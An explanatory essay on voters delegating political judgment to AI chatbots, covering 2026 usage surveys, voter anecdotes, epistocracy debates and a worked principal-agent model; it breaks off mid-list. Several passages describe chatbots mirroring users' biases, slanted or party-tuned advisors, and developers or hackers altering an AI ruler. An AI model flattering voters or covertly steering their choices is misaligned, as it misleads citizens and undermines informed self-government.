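# Delegating Political Judgment to AI Advisors

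## What delegating political judgment means, and how many citizens do it

Delegating political judgment to an AI advisor means letting an AI system decide a political question for a citizen, or in effect settle it. Political judgment is deciding what one's community should do or who should govern it, including which values to weigh and how much. An AI advisor is any AI system that a citizen consults about such questions, usually a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Voters had automated help before chatbots existed. Many people in the Netherlands, for example, prepare for elections with StemWijzer or Kieskompas, which are voting advice applications, websites that use a published rule to compare a user's answers on policy questions with the parties' positions. A chatbot follows no such rule and accepts almost any question in ordinary language.

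Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, had dozens of local contests on her ballot for the 2026 primary. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), she photographed the ballot, gave Claude the picture and asked whom to vote for. Claude first declined to recommend anyone, because Anthropic trains it to avoid political answers that could expose a bias. Taylor then rephrased her request, asking for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude produced voter guides and a description of each race. She also wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor, from reaching the two-person general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced.

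Claude and its competitors run on large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the program to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds helpfully and keeps to the company's rules. Many chatbots also search the web and build their answers from the pages they retrieve. None of this requires a verified table of candidates' positions. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that a voting tool should ideally rest on such a table, and that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find.

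### Four degrees of delegation

How much judgment a citizen delegates depends on what they ask for. Asking for facts delegates the least. Rikki Powers, a 31-year-old Democrat in Baltimore, photographed his ballot before the Maryland primary and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links and filled in the ballot right away. This took an hour, compared with roughly 20 hours the last time he voted. Powers weighed the facts himself, but Claude's summary determined which facts he had to weigh.

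A voter can also hand over the comparison by asking which party or candidate fits his stated views. Chris Johnson of Atlanta, a registered Republican who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May 2026 primary was the most libertarian. When the chatbot gave no direct answer, he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. For years Johnson had used the local newspaper to make that comparison. This time he felt "a bit lazy" and was not sure everything the chatbot told him was correct.

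Further along, a citizen asks whom to vote for and follows the advice. This can amount to deference, which means adopting an advisor's conclusion because the advisor holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, came close to this when he used ChatGPT to help him choose candidates for mayor and several other offices. He lacked the time and desire to do his usual research, and said of the chatbot, "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." A voter who considers an advisor's argument for a candidate and finds it convincing has not deferred, because the voter has still judged the question, with help.

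An AI proxy votes or deliberates in a person's place, using a model of that person's views. A proxy might use a citizen's answers to old policy questions to predict her position on a new one, then cast her vote in a referendum she has not heard about. Public elections do not yet allow such proxies, which exist only in proposals and experiments.

Voters move from one degree of delegation to the next without much noticing. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, had 61 candidates for governor on his ballot. He uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates were closest to his values, narrowed the choice to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, and then asked how to vote strategically. He chose Becerra and filled in the whole ballot in under half an hour. He called it the most informed voting he had ever done. It is hard to tell at which message he stopped gathering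 information and started taking advice.

### Facts and values

Most political questions involve both facts and values. In Taylor's case, Pratt's chances of reaching the top two, the likely votes for Bass and Raman, and their records in office were matters of fact or forecast. Whether keeping Pratt out should matter more than backing the candidate with the better programme was a question of value.

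The difference matters because an advisor can know more than the voter about facts but has no comparable advantage on values. An advisor can have better information about a candidate's votes, and anyone can check its answer against the record, so a voter who defers on that point gives up little. Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers, but even they have no agreed test for who knows them, and a citizen's own priorities are part of what her vote is supposed to express. If an advisor slips in a weighting of values along with the facts, it replaces the voter's judgment where she has the least reason to rely on the advisor. Fact-checking will not catch this, since every sentence in the advice may be true.

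In practice the two parts are hard to separate. Identifying the "most libertarian" candidate can require a value judgment as well as a voting record. One candidate may have voted for lower taxes and wider police powers, and another for the reverse, so ranking them requires deciding how much each liberty counts. If the user doesn't decide, the chatbot's answer will still depend on some weighting. A policy preference can also depend on a factual belief. A tenant may favour rent control because she expects it to bring more flats onto the market. An advisor that matches her to a party based on that view also relies on her expectation, whether or not it is right.

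### What "accurate" advice could mean

People who call AI voting advice accurate or inaccurate may be using any of three standards. One is whether the facts are true. Chatbots can fail this one. When the British think tank Demos tested five AI products during the 2026 Scottish campaign, it found errors including a wrong election date and an invented candidate (Local Government Lawyer, 2026).

Another standard is whether the advice matches the voter's own views. Political scientists call the closeness between a party's positions and a voter's congruence, and they usually weight each issue by how much it matters to the voter. An advisor could describe every manifesto accurately and still fail this standard by misreading the voter. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) treats invented facts and misclassified political views as separate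 risks. A match is also harder to check than a fact such as a date. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked a chatbot which candidates best matched his values. He then checked his picks with friends who knew local politics better, and they endorsed his reasoning. Rand also warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases and to describe candidates from the voter's point of view, so a flattering match can be inaccurate.

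The remaining standard is whether following the advice leaves the community better off. Advice that matches a voter's views perfectly fails this standard if the policy she wants turns out to do harm. Critics who worry about voter ignorance usually have this standard in mind. It is the hardest to apply because consequences take years to appear, and people with different values disagree about which consequences are good.

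### How many citizens do it

Surveys of the practice often combine seeking information with seeking a recommendation, though the numbers for the two can differ widely. The best American figures come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 US adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. Use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among those 50 and over (4%). According to a news summary, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted information on candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had seen or heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions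 about how to choose whom to vote for.

That last group is about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people. The estimate is rough, because only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information and the margin of error among them was plus or minus 5.7 points. It is also weak evidence of deference, since a person can ask for suggestions on how to choose and then ignore them. The estimate may also be too low, because the survey closed more than two weeks before election day and voters often look for advice in the last few days.

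Commentary on AI and elections often repeats a British finding, which Erikson gives as one in seven voters being open to using chatbots to decide how to vote and nearly 5% having already done so. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026), the source of the finding, surveyed 2,137 UK adults. It found that 4.5% had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. It also found that 20.3% used chatbots to find political information, compared with 9% in a 2024 study with a different sample. The survey's figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. Its sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but 93.1% of respondents had used a chatbot before and more than a third did so every day. The question about voting was also broader than Pew's, which asked about only one election.

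In Scotland, the share of voters who used chatbots for voting advice was closer to the share who used them for information. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed voters with the polling firm Survation in the week before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election. About one in ten had used a chatbot to research policies, learn about candidates or check claims. Overall, 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for, as had 13% of 16- to 24-year-olds. Users most often gave speed as their reason. Only 13% of respondents thought AI's political information completely or very accurate, and 40% thought it biased, a view most common among the young people who used it most.

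Two surveys measured how people in France used AI around the municipal elections of March 2026. Craplet, Lapointe and Zulfikarpasic (2026), in *IA et politique*, polled 1,000 adults in December 2025. A quarter had already asked an AI model about a politician or a party, and 27% intended to use one to learn about the municipal candidates' programmes and help them choose. Asked what they would most want to know from such a tool, about 30% picked the candidate or party closest to their own ideas, while 39% picked the main measures in a programme. Lévy (2026), in *IA et politique*, used an online survey of 4,145 registered voters in communes of at least 3,500 inhabitants, conducted on the day of the first round. Only 11% had used AI to inform themselves during the campaign, which put it last among fourteen sources.

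In a separate question in the same survey, 16% of respondents said AI had helped them make their choice. For 7% it had confirmed an existing choice, 5% had changed their minds, and 4% had not known what to do until AI helped them. People who got help choosing presumably also got information from AI, so this figure should be no higher than the 11% who listed AI as an information source. The most likely explanation is the form of the questions, since one had respondents tick sources from a long list and the other gave them three ways of saying yes. The 16% is therefore best read as an upper limit. Help with choosing was most common among voters under 25 (35%) and those with the lowest incomes (28%). Of those who got such help, 57% had decided how to vote on the day or in the few days before, compared with 35% of everyone else.

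In the United States too, more people seem to plan to use chatbots for political information than actually do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots that autumn. That is nearly twice the share of adults that Pew found actually doing so in October. The comparison is loose because the populations and questions differ.

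The Dutch figure measures only intentions. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% were likely to, 13% might and 77% were unlikely to. The question did not separate people who meant to ask whom to vote for from people who meant to ask what a party thinks about housing, but AlgoSoc presented the 10% as people who would ask for voting advice, and Erikson did the same. Almost seven in ten respondents worried that other people would get incorrect political information from AI.

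People become more wary of AI as they delegate more political judgment to it. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Asked about using one to help decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms, 63% were not comfortable, including 38% who were not at all comfortable. Discomfort differed little by party, at 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats, but more by age, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable, against 22% of those 65 and over. More than a third of adults were therefore comfortable with a practice that only about 3% reported in October, so its use could grow. In Britain, Yousefi and colleagues similarly found that respondents generally trusted political information from AI, except for help with voting decisions.

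No comparable survey covers AI proxies. The nearest evidence concerns AI replacing representatives rather than voters. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* describes a study of British and Japanese opinion in which 80% of UK respondents opposed letting AI or robots make political decisions instead of members of parliament, though many accepted that MPs might use AI to sift evidence or test policies.

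## Epistocracy, and what changes when the expert is an AI that everyone can consult

Citizens who follow an AI advisor usually do so because it seems to know more than they do. Philosophers have long debated whether knowing more should bring political power. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, introduced the word epistocracy for a political system that gives more formal power to people judged more knowledgeable. Most defenders of epistocracy have had human experts in mind. Their arguments and the standard objections change when the expert is an AI, and how they change depends largely on whether the AI rules or only advises citizens who keep equal votes.

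### The argument from voter ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible voter may stay uninformed. Let B be the value to her of the better candidate winning, p the chance that her vote decides the election, and C the value of the time and effort she would spend finding out which candidate is better. Studying the candidates is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than C. In a national election, p is so small that even a modest C exceeds p × B. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Brennan (2016), a philosopher at Georgetown and the best-known defender of epistocracy, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that votes are like lottery tickets. Someone offered $10 million for passing an economics exam would probably study for it, but would not study for a one-in-100-million chance of the same prize, which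 is worth ten cents.

AI advisors reduce the effort of becoming informed (C), as Rikki Powers found in Baltimore, but they don't change the probability that one vote decides the election (p). A voter who gets an answer in seconds therefore still has little to gain from spending an evening checking it.

Surveys support Downs. According to Brennan, sixty years of them show that the median voter does not know basic facts such as the unemployment rate, or whether it is rising. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, adds that many voters cannot identify their representatives or describe what important institutions do. Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that voters' mistakes lean in one direction, which makes their ignorance matter more. If 98% of voters instead chose at random, they would split about evenly, and the informed 2% would decide the result.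 He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who compared the economic beliefs of ordinary Americans with those of economists and found systematic errors, and Andrew Healy, who found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. He also cites Scott Althaus, who estimated what the American public would want if its demographic make-up stayed the same but everyone had full political knowledge, and found that these preferences differed systematically from the real ones.

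Althaus's estimates come closest to what an epistocrat needs, because they separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of race, income and similar factors. They show that informed people want different things, but not that they want better things. Well-informed partisans are often just better at finding facts that suit a conclusion they already hold. Voter ignorance can also be used to argue for changes other than epistocracy. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) points out that Caplan would hand more decisions to markets, and that the legal scholar Ilya Somin would limit the powers of democratic government.

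### Brennan's competence principle and his proposals

Brennan's case rests on what ignorant voters do to other people. His competence principle holds that it is unjust to deprive citizens of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or unreasonably, or made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He defends the principle by analogy with a jury. If jurors convict while ignoring the evidence, or because they dislike the defendant's religion, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if he is guilty and the same jurors decided every other case well. Elections also impose momentous decisions by force on people who cannot opt out. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that universal suffrage violates it.

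Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) made the argument for epistocracy widely known, and he has suggested several ways to act on it. A government could restrict voting to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give everyone one vote and extra votes to those who pass. It could also hold an enfranchisement lottery, which picks 10,000 citizens at random just before an election and lets only them vote, after they complete a competence-building exercise.

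Another proposal, which Brennan calls enlightened preference voting, leaves everyone with a vote. Citizens vote, state their policy preferences, take a short knowledge test and give their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would support if everyone were well informed. Suppose 60% of young renters who fail the test favour a tariff, and 30% of those who pass do. The method would count young renters as 30% in favour. The government enacts the estimated preferences instead of the expressed ones. An AI proxy could apply the same idea to one person at a time by voting as its owner would if she knew more.

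### Who made the expert boss?

Estlund agrees with Brennan on a good deal. He accepts that some answers to political questions are better than others, and that some citizens know more of the better answers. He denies that this entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he points out that if being right were enough, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend only on whether they are correct. His own argument runs:

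1. One person's power over another is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view. A qualified view may be mistaken, but it may not be crazy or vicious.
2. Any claim that a particular group of citizens knows best is open to some qualified objection.
3. So no such claim can justify giving that group more power.

Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Mulligan argues that the same test would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Brennan avoids the dispute by claiming only that incompetent people should not rule, which is a weaker claim than that experts should. He accepts for the sake of argument that a voting exam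 would fail Estlund's test, and compares the exam to the voting age, which also draws a line that some reasonable people reject.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) raises a further problem for his own side, the defenders of democracy. Adults may overrule a young child when the child's competence is low enough and they can prevent a serious mistake. In a democracy, each citizen is subject to the others on the same terms, and a right to that symmetry might also give way if voters were incompetent enough and some alternative were much better. Estlund does not concede that the right gives way, but he thinks defenders of democracy need to answer this objection.

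Estlund's original objection would apply in full to an AI ruler, since reasonable people would dispute its judgments on abortion or immigration however well it forecast inflation. Brennan's modest claim would not help, because he would have to disqualify every human voter and would still need a positive reason to put the AI in their place. The competence gap is a better argument for AI rule, because it widens as AI improves. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a danger in relying on this argument. Citizens authorise a human leader conditionally, as rough equals, but their authorisation of an AI that everyone regards as superintelligent would become unconditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment.

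Estlund's objection does not apply to an AI that only advises, because the advisor has no power to justify. Brennan describes a voter, Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister endorses some of them. He allows that trusting her sister might make Sally a competent voter, and an AI advisor could fill the same role. Disagreement about experts is also less of a problem for advice than for authority. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a pluralistic society may have reason to follow different experts, which undermines any one expert's claim to authority over them all. Citizens who only take advice can each choose their own source. Estlund's objection would apply again if most voters deferred to the same advisor, because it would then settle elections without anyone having authorised it to.

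### Unrepresentative experts

The demographic objection concerns the quality of decisions. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund grants that education makes people better at ruling, other things being equal. But educated people may also be more likely to have some trait that damages judgment, and this could cancel the benefit. If the people who sought education happened to be more racist than others, for example, giving them extra votes could make decisions worse.

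An epistocrat could respond by picking a subset of the educated that matches the whole population by race, class and gender. Estlund answers that this subset might still contain too many racists, and nobody could reliably measure this, or too many people with a distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Since the justification must be acceptable to every qualified view, he needs to show only that a reasonable person could suspect such a trait, not that it exists. Ingham and Wiens generalise the point in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that any procedure that selects voters by their observed competence will often introduce a bias.

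Brennan has several replies to the demographic objection. The enfranchisement lottery draws its voters at random, and enlightened preference voting counts everyone, so neither gives extra weight to an unrepresentative elite. He argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that, for other systems, the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions. If a fair exam excluded more members of disadvantaged groups, he would blame the earlier injustice that held them back and keep the exam, just as a shortage of surgeons from those groups is no reason to stop requiring medical degrees. The surgeon comparison is weak, because a patient can choose a surgeon, while an excluded citizen must obey whatever government the others elect. Gibbons gives a stronger reply in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, arguing that the reasoning behind the objection also applies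 to democracy.

An AI ruler belongs to no class and pays no taxes, so the familiar worry that rulers favour people like themselves doesn't apply. But it could still have biases that nobody suspects. A language model learns from text written far more by some groups than others, and its developers then shape its answers. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an AI ruler clever enough to reason its way past the biases in its sources. A reasonable person could still suspect that whatever makes a model competent also biases it in ways nobody has tested for. One advantage of AI over an educated elite is that researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times while changing one detail, such as the race of the people affected. This can reveal biases that would stay hidden in an electorate, but only the ones researchers look for.

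An AI that only advises gives no group extra votes. It may even help the people whom a voter exam would exclude, since the youngest and poorest voters in France reported such help most often. The help improves their votes only if the advice is good, and a bias in a popular advisor would reach many of them at once.

Gibbons also discusses María Pía Méndez's related objection that a well-informed elite would not know how less informed citizens want the government to carry out its policies. Gibbons doubts that this information is valuable enough to outweigh the benefits of epistocracy. An AI ruler could reduce the gap by surveying everyone continuously. But *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that people ought to take part in deliberation about their own interests, and answering a survey does not do that. Citizens with an AI advisor can still vote and take part in deliberation.

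### Who decides that the AI is competent?

Even if the competent were free of bias, people would disagree about who they are. Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the disagreement objection. In an example from Brennan himself, one candidate would undermine civil liberties but help the economy grow, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. An exam on economics would exclude some voters who reasonably think that civil liberties should decide this election. Competence also includes being motivated to vote morally, and Kogelmann's *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that an exam cannot test for that. In response, Brennan proposes using an existing test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting voters choose the test. He thinks voters may know what makes a good voter even if they cannot work out the economics of trade.

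With an AI ruler, somebody has to certify the machine instead of the voters. Examiners can compare its forecasts with what later happens, but they have no comparable way to check its values. If experts certify those values, they hold much of the power that epistocracy would have given them directly. If voters do it, the decision falls to people whose competence the argument for AI rule denies. Brennan could reply again that recognising competence is easier than having it, but it is not easy to judge a system that will decide every policy, including how to trade one value against another.

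The same choice arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values. Some proponents of democratic approaches would let the people an AI affects choose its values, arguing that these people know best what is good for them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that such proponents still have to show that this would produce better results, and that expert-led approaches could not gain the same benefits in another way.

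When the AI only advises, the state needs no official test of competence, because each citizen can decide which advisor to trust. But citizens choose among a few products, and the companies behind them decide what counts as a proper political answer. Claude's first answer to Mia Taylor, for instance, reflected Anthropic's rules rather than public ones. A voter who knows little about politics is also badly placed to notice when an advisor is wrong, which makes it hard to recognise a trustworthy one.

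### Abuse of the exam and of the model

Whoever writes a voting exam can design it to exclude the other side's supporters, as Brennan concedes. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run a good exam, although he thinks Italy needs one more. He suggests starting with a trial in a relatively uncorrupt American state such as New Hampshire. He also expects citizens to watch an exam closely, because they get angry about attempts to stop people voting, and he notes that democracies suffer from abuse too. Gibbons defends epistocracy against several other objections but takes this one more seriously, and he thinks the harm from corruption could outweigh the benefits of epistocracy.

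Lechterman notes that an AI ruler does not get tired and would be hard to bribe. But its developers or hackers could change all of a government's decisions by altering a single system, so abuse is a greater danger than with an exam. An abuser could do less with an AI that only advises, because it cannot take away anyone's vote and its users can compare its answers with those of a competitor or a newspaper. They may not think to do so if the slant is small, since each of them sees only their own conversations.

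### Donahue's objection from collective moral achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Sean Donahue (2025), a philosopher at the Australian National University, uses the case of rule by AI to argue that these debates have missed what is fundamentally wrong with epistocracy. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He claims that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy.

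The claim is convincing for the familiar form of the demographic objection. It is also convincing for the complaint that epistocracy ranks some citizens above others, since an AI ruler would leave them all equally powerless. It is harder to accept for the identification problem, because Donahue defines the AI as more accurate, whereas a real government would have to establish this to the satisfaction of people who disagree about what counts as correct. The government would also still have to meet Estlund's demand for a justification acceptable to every qualified view.

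Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is meant to explain why AI rule would be wrong even if those objections fail. He holds that a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, should have an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He argues that no form of epistocracy provides that opportunity, so all forms are flawed, however often the ruler is right. On this view, democracy has a value that does not depend on voters outperforming an AI.

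The people of a country that ends slavery after decades of petitions, speeches and votes have achieved something together. If an AI ruler had abolished slavery on its first day in office, the injustice would have ended sooner, but the people could not have taken credit for it. Individuals under AI rule could still be brave or generous in their own lives, but they could not together correct a wrong in their laws.

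The main difficulty, as the example shows, is that the enslaved would have suffered through those decades, and it is hard to see why they should have waited so that their country could earn its achievement. The objection is more plausible as a claim about one loss to weigh against others than as a reason to reject AI rule whatever its results. It is also unclear whether a people can achieve anything beyond what its members do. Estlund notes that philosophers still disagree about whether groups are genuine agents, and that a self-governing group would not by itself make its members self-governing. Without assuming group agents, a defender of Donahue could appeal to what citizens achieve by acting together, which most people recognise in a strike or a campaign.

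If an AI only advises, citizens can still share in political achievements, but whether they do depends on how much they delegate. Those who ask a chatbot for the facts about a reform, argue over it and vote for it have a share in the result. If most voters supported the reform only because their advisors recommended it, the people could take little credit for it.

### If an AI governed better

Lechterman asks how much of the case for democracy would survive if an AI produced better outcomes. He imagines an "algocrat" that studies everything available in digital form, takes citizens' preferences into account, and then rules by its own judgment about justice and the common good. He argues that, to be consistent, people who value democracy only for its results would have to hand over power once engineers had overcome bias, hacking and the risk of manipulation. People who value democracy as an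 expression of social equality also have difficulty objecting, because the algocrat is not a member of society and claims no privileges over anyone.

The remaining defence, in his view, is that citizens would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, and suspects that many people would give up that agency for a far less unjust society. Some already seem open to the trade. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons.

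Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives self-government more weight and approaches it through lotteries. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected parliaments with legislatures of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. Each would handle a single subject, such as farming or tax. Members would serve for three years, with a hundred newcomers every year. Wealthy interests would have less reason to court people with such brief and narrow influence. Guerrero expects the laws to be better and more responsive to public opinion. Lachlan Umbers objects that the wealthy could instead fund the experts who advise the members. Language models might supply that advice, a possibility that Špecián explores for democratic assemblies in general in *Machine Advisors*, but they could also invent facts or impose values of their own.

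Slater shows that Guerrero's reasons would support much more than lotteries. He imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that drafts laws using data from the whole population. It could weigh everyone's views equally, respond between elections and consider more factors than any legislator. If responsiveness and good government are all that matter in choosing a system, and Landru does best on both, then a society that can build Landru ought to let it legislate. Slater grants for the sake of argument that Landru would perform this well, but he rejects the assumption that nothing else matters. Guerrero doesn't hold that assumption either.

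According to Slater, Landru's subjects lack authorisation. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs her employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. Likewise, a society governs itself only if it decides important matters, even if someone else could correctly guess what it would have decided. Authorisation must be regular, so an occasional vote to keep Landru in power would not be enough. The public must also have access to the reasons for a policy, although some citizens can explain them to the rest. This rules out an AI whose workings nobody can explain. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar concern from Bertsou and colleagues, that experts and AI both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but AI can make those decisions harder to question.

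Slater would let an AI draft laws if citizens then had a say on them and could learn the reasons. By the same standard, voters who use AI advisors can still authorise a government if they understand something of what they are choosing and why. A voter who uploads her ballot and copies the AI's answers does not meet this condition. The condition applies to the public as a whole, so a few such voters would do little harm, but if most voters did the same, the government they elected would lack informed authorisation.

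## When handing a decision to a better-informed agent helps

An AI that only advises can still leave a voter worse off than if she had decided alone. Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of delegation, in which a principal has to make a decision but lacks information, and an agent has the information but may have different aims. For example, a driver with squealing brakes is a principal, and her mechanic is the agent. The mechanic knows whether the brakes need replacing but earns more if he replaces them, so the driver can't tell whether he recommends new brakes because she needs them or because he wants the money.

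Voters face the same difficulty with parties, newspapers and chatbots. So do legislators, who have hundreds or thousands of bills to consider, leave the fact-finding to committees and civil servants, and use shortcuts to decide most votes. Even professionals normally rely on other people's knowledge, so the useful question is when this works.

### Knowledge, shared interests and outside checks

In their influential 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins call a voter competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information (Lupia 2004). In their model, a speaker tells a listener that an option is better or worse than the alternative, and the listener then chooses. The speaker can lie. The listener doesn't know which option is better for her, whether the speaker's interests match her own (probability c), or whether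 he knows anything about the matter (probability k).

A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if his interests match the listener's and lies if they conflict. A speaker who knows nothing says whatever seems likely to produce the outcome he prefers. Lupia proves that the listener has reason to believe the speaker only if she thinks the probability that they share interests (c) is above 0.5 and the probability that he is knowledgeable (k) is above zero. At c = 0.5, a recommendation is as likely to come from a liar as from an honest speaker, so she learns nothing from it. Even when both conditions are met, a listener who already leans one way needs a higher c before advice should move her. Whether the speaker can persuade her depends on her beliefs about his interests and knowledge, but she chooses well only if those beliefs are correct.

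A listener can also learn from a speaker whose motives she doubts if something outside the conversation keeps him honest. Verification gives her some chance of finding out the truth whatever he says. A penalty can outweigh what he would gain by lying. If speaking takes effort or money, his willingness to speak anyway shows that the outcome matters to him. A law-journal review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who are likely to believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine those witnesses and prosecutors can charge them with perjury.

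Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in the laboratory and in surveys. Laboratory subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, after hearing advice from another subject. Hidden die rolls determined what the advisor knew and whether he earned money when they succeeded or when they failed. Some trials added penalties for lying or a chance of verification. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without detailed information in a range of such settings. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, some respondents heard that the talk show host Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue supported or opposed building more prisons. Lupia interprets the answers to mean that a host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they agreed with him, and that ideology mattered only through those two beliefs.

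In 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance reform initiatives after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. Using an exit poll, Lupia found that poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. They did not need to share the industry's aims, since a driver who wanted lower premiums could treat its support for an initiative as a reason to vote no. The study shows that one easily learned fact can replace a lot of reading, though it does not establish whether the well-informed voters chose well.

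### A worked example

Suppose a voter has to pick one of two options, and on her own she picks the one that better serves her aims with probability p = 0.55, slightly better than a coin toss. An advisor judges which option that is correctly with probability q = 0.8. The advisor shares her aims with probability a, and otherwise wants the opposite result. If she follows the advice, she can end up with the better option in two ways:

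- The advisor shares her aims and judges correctly. The probability of this is aq.
- The advisor wants the opposite result but judges wrongly, and so recommends the better option by mistake. The probability of this is (1 − a)(1 − q).

Following the advice therefore helps only if

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) > p.

With these numbers the left side is 0.2 + 0.6a, so delegating helps only if a, the probability that the advisor shares her aims, exceeds about 0.58. Delegating raises her chance of choosing well from 0.55 to 0.74 if a = 0.9, but lowers it to 0.50 if a = 0.5.

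Rearranging gives the general condition a > (p + q − 1) / (2q − 1), for any advisor better than chance. Extra knowledge can do little to make up for doubtful aims. With p at 0.55, raising q from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the required a only from 0.58 to 0.56, and for a voter who does no worse than chance it never falls below Lupia's 0.5. When a is under 0.5, a more knowledgeable advisor makes the voter less likely to choose correctly. At a = 0.4, her chance is 0.44 if q is 0.8 and 0.41 if q is 0.95. A voter who already knows a good deal should also be harder to convince. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, she needs an a of at least 0.83.

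Much depends on the assumption that an advisor with different aims favours the opposite result. If such an advisor is instead indifferent to the voter's aims, so that its advice is no better or worse for her than a coin toss, she needs 0.8a + 0.5(1 − a) to exceed 0.55, which happens once a exceeds about 0.17. A chatbot whose answers weight the issues differently from the voter may be close to this case. A chatbot tuned to favour one party is closer to the hostile case for voters whom another party would serve better.

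Most of the harm comes from the voter's uncertainty about what the advisor wants. If she knew it wanted the opposite result, she could do the opposite of what it recommended and be right 80% of the time. If she believes that a, the chance that it wants the same result she does, is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, she expects to choose well 68% of the time but does so only 50% of the time, which is worse than she would have done alone. Checks help, as Lupia's model predicts. An advisor with a = 0.4 is not worth following, but if the voter also has a one-in-five chance of discovering the right answer before she votes, her chance of choosing well rises from 44% to 55.2%, just above what she could manage alone.

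The calculation assumes that the voter's aims are already settled. If she is still deciding how much she cares about taxes compared with schools, neither option is better for her yet, so no advisor can be 80% accurate about which one is.

### Choosing between experts

To use the inequality, a voter has to estimate the advisor's knowledge and aims, and she usually lacks the expertise to do so directly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He proposed five kinds of evidence:

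- The arguments the experts give. A layperson may not follow the technical claims, but she can notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them.
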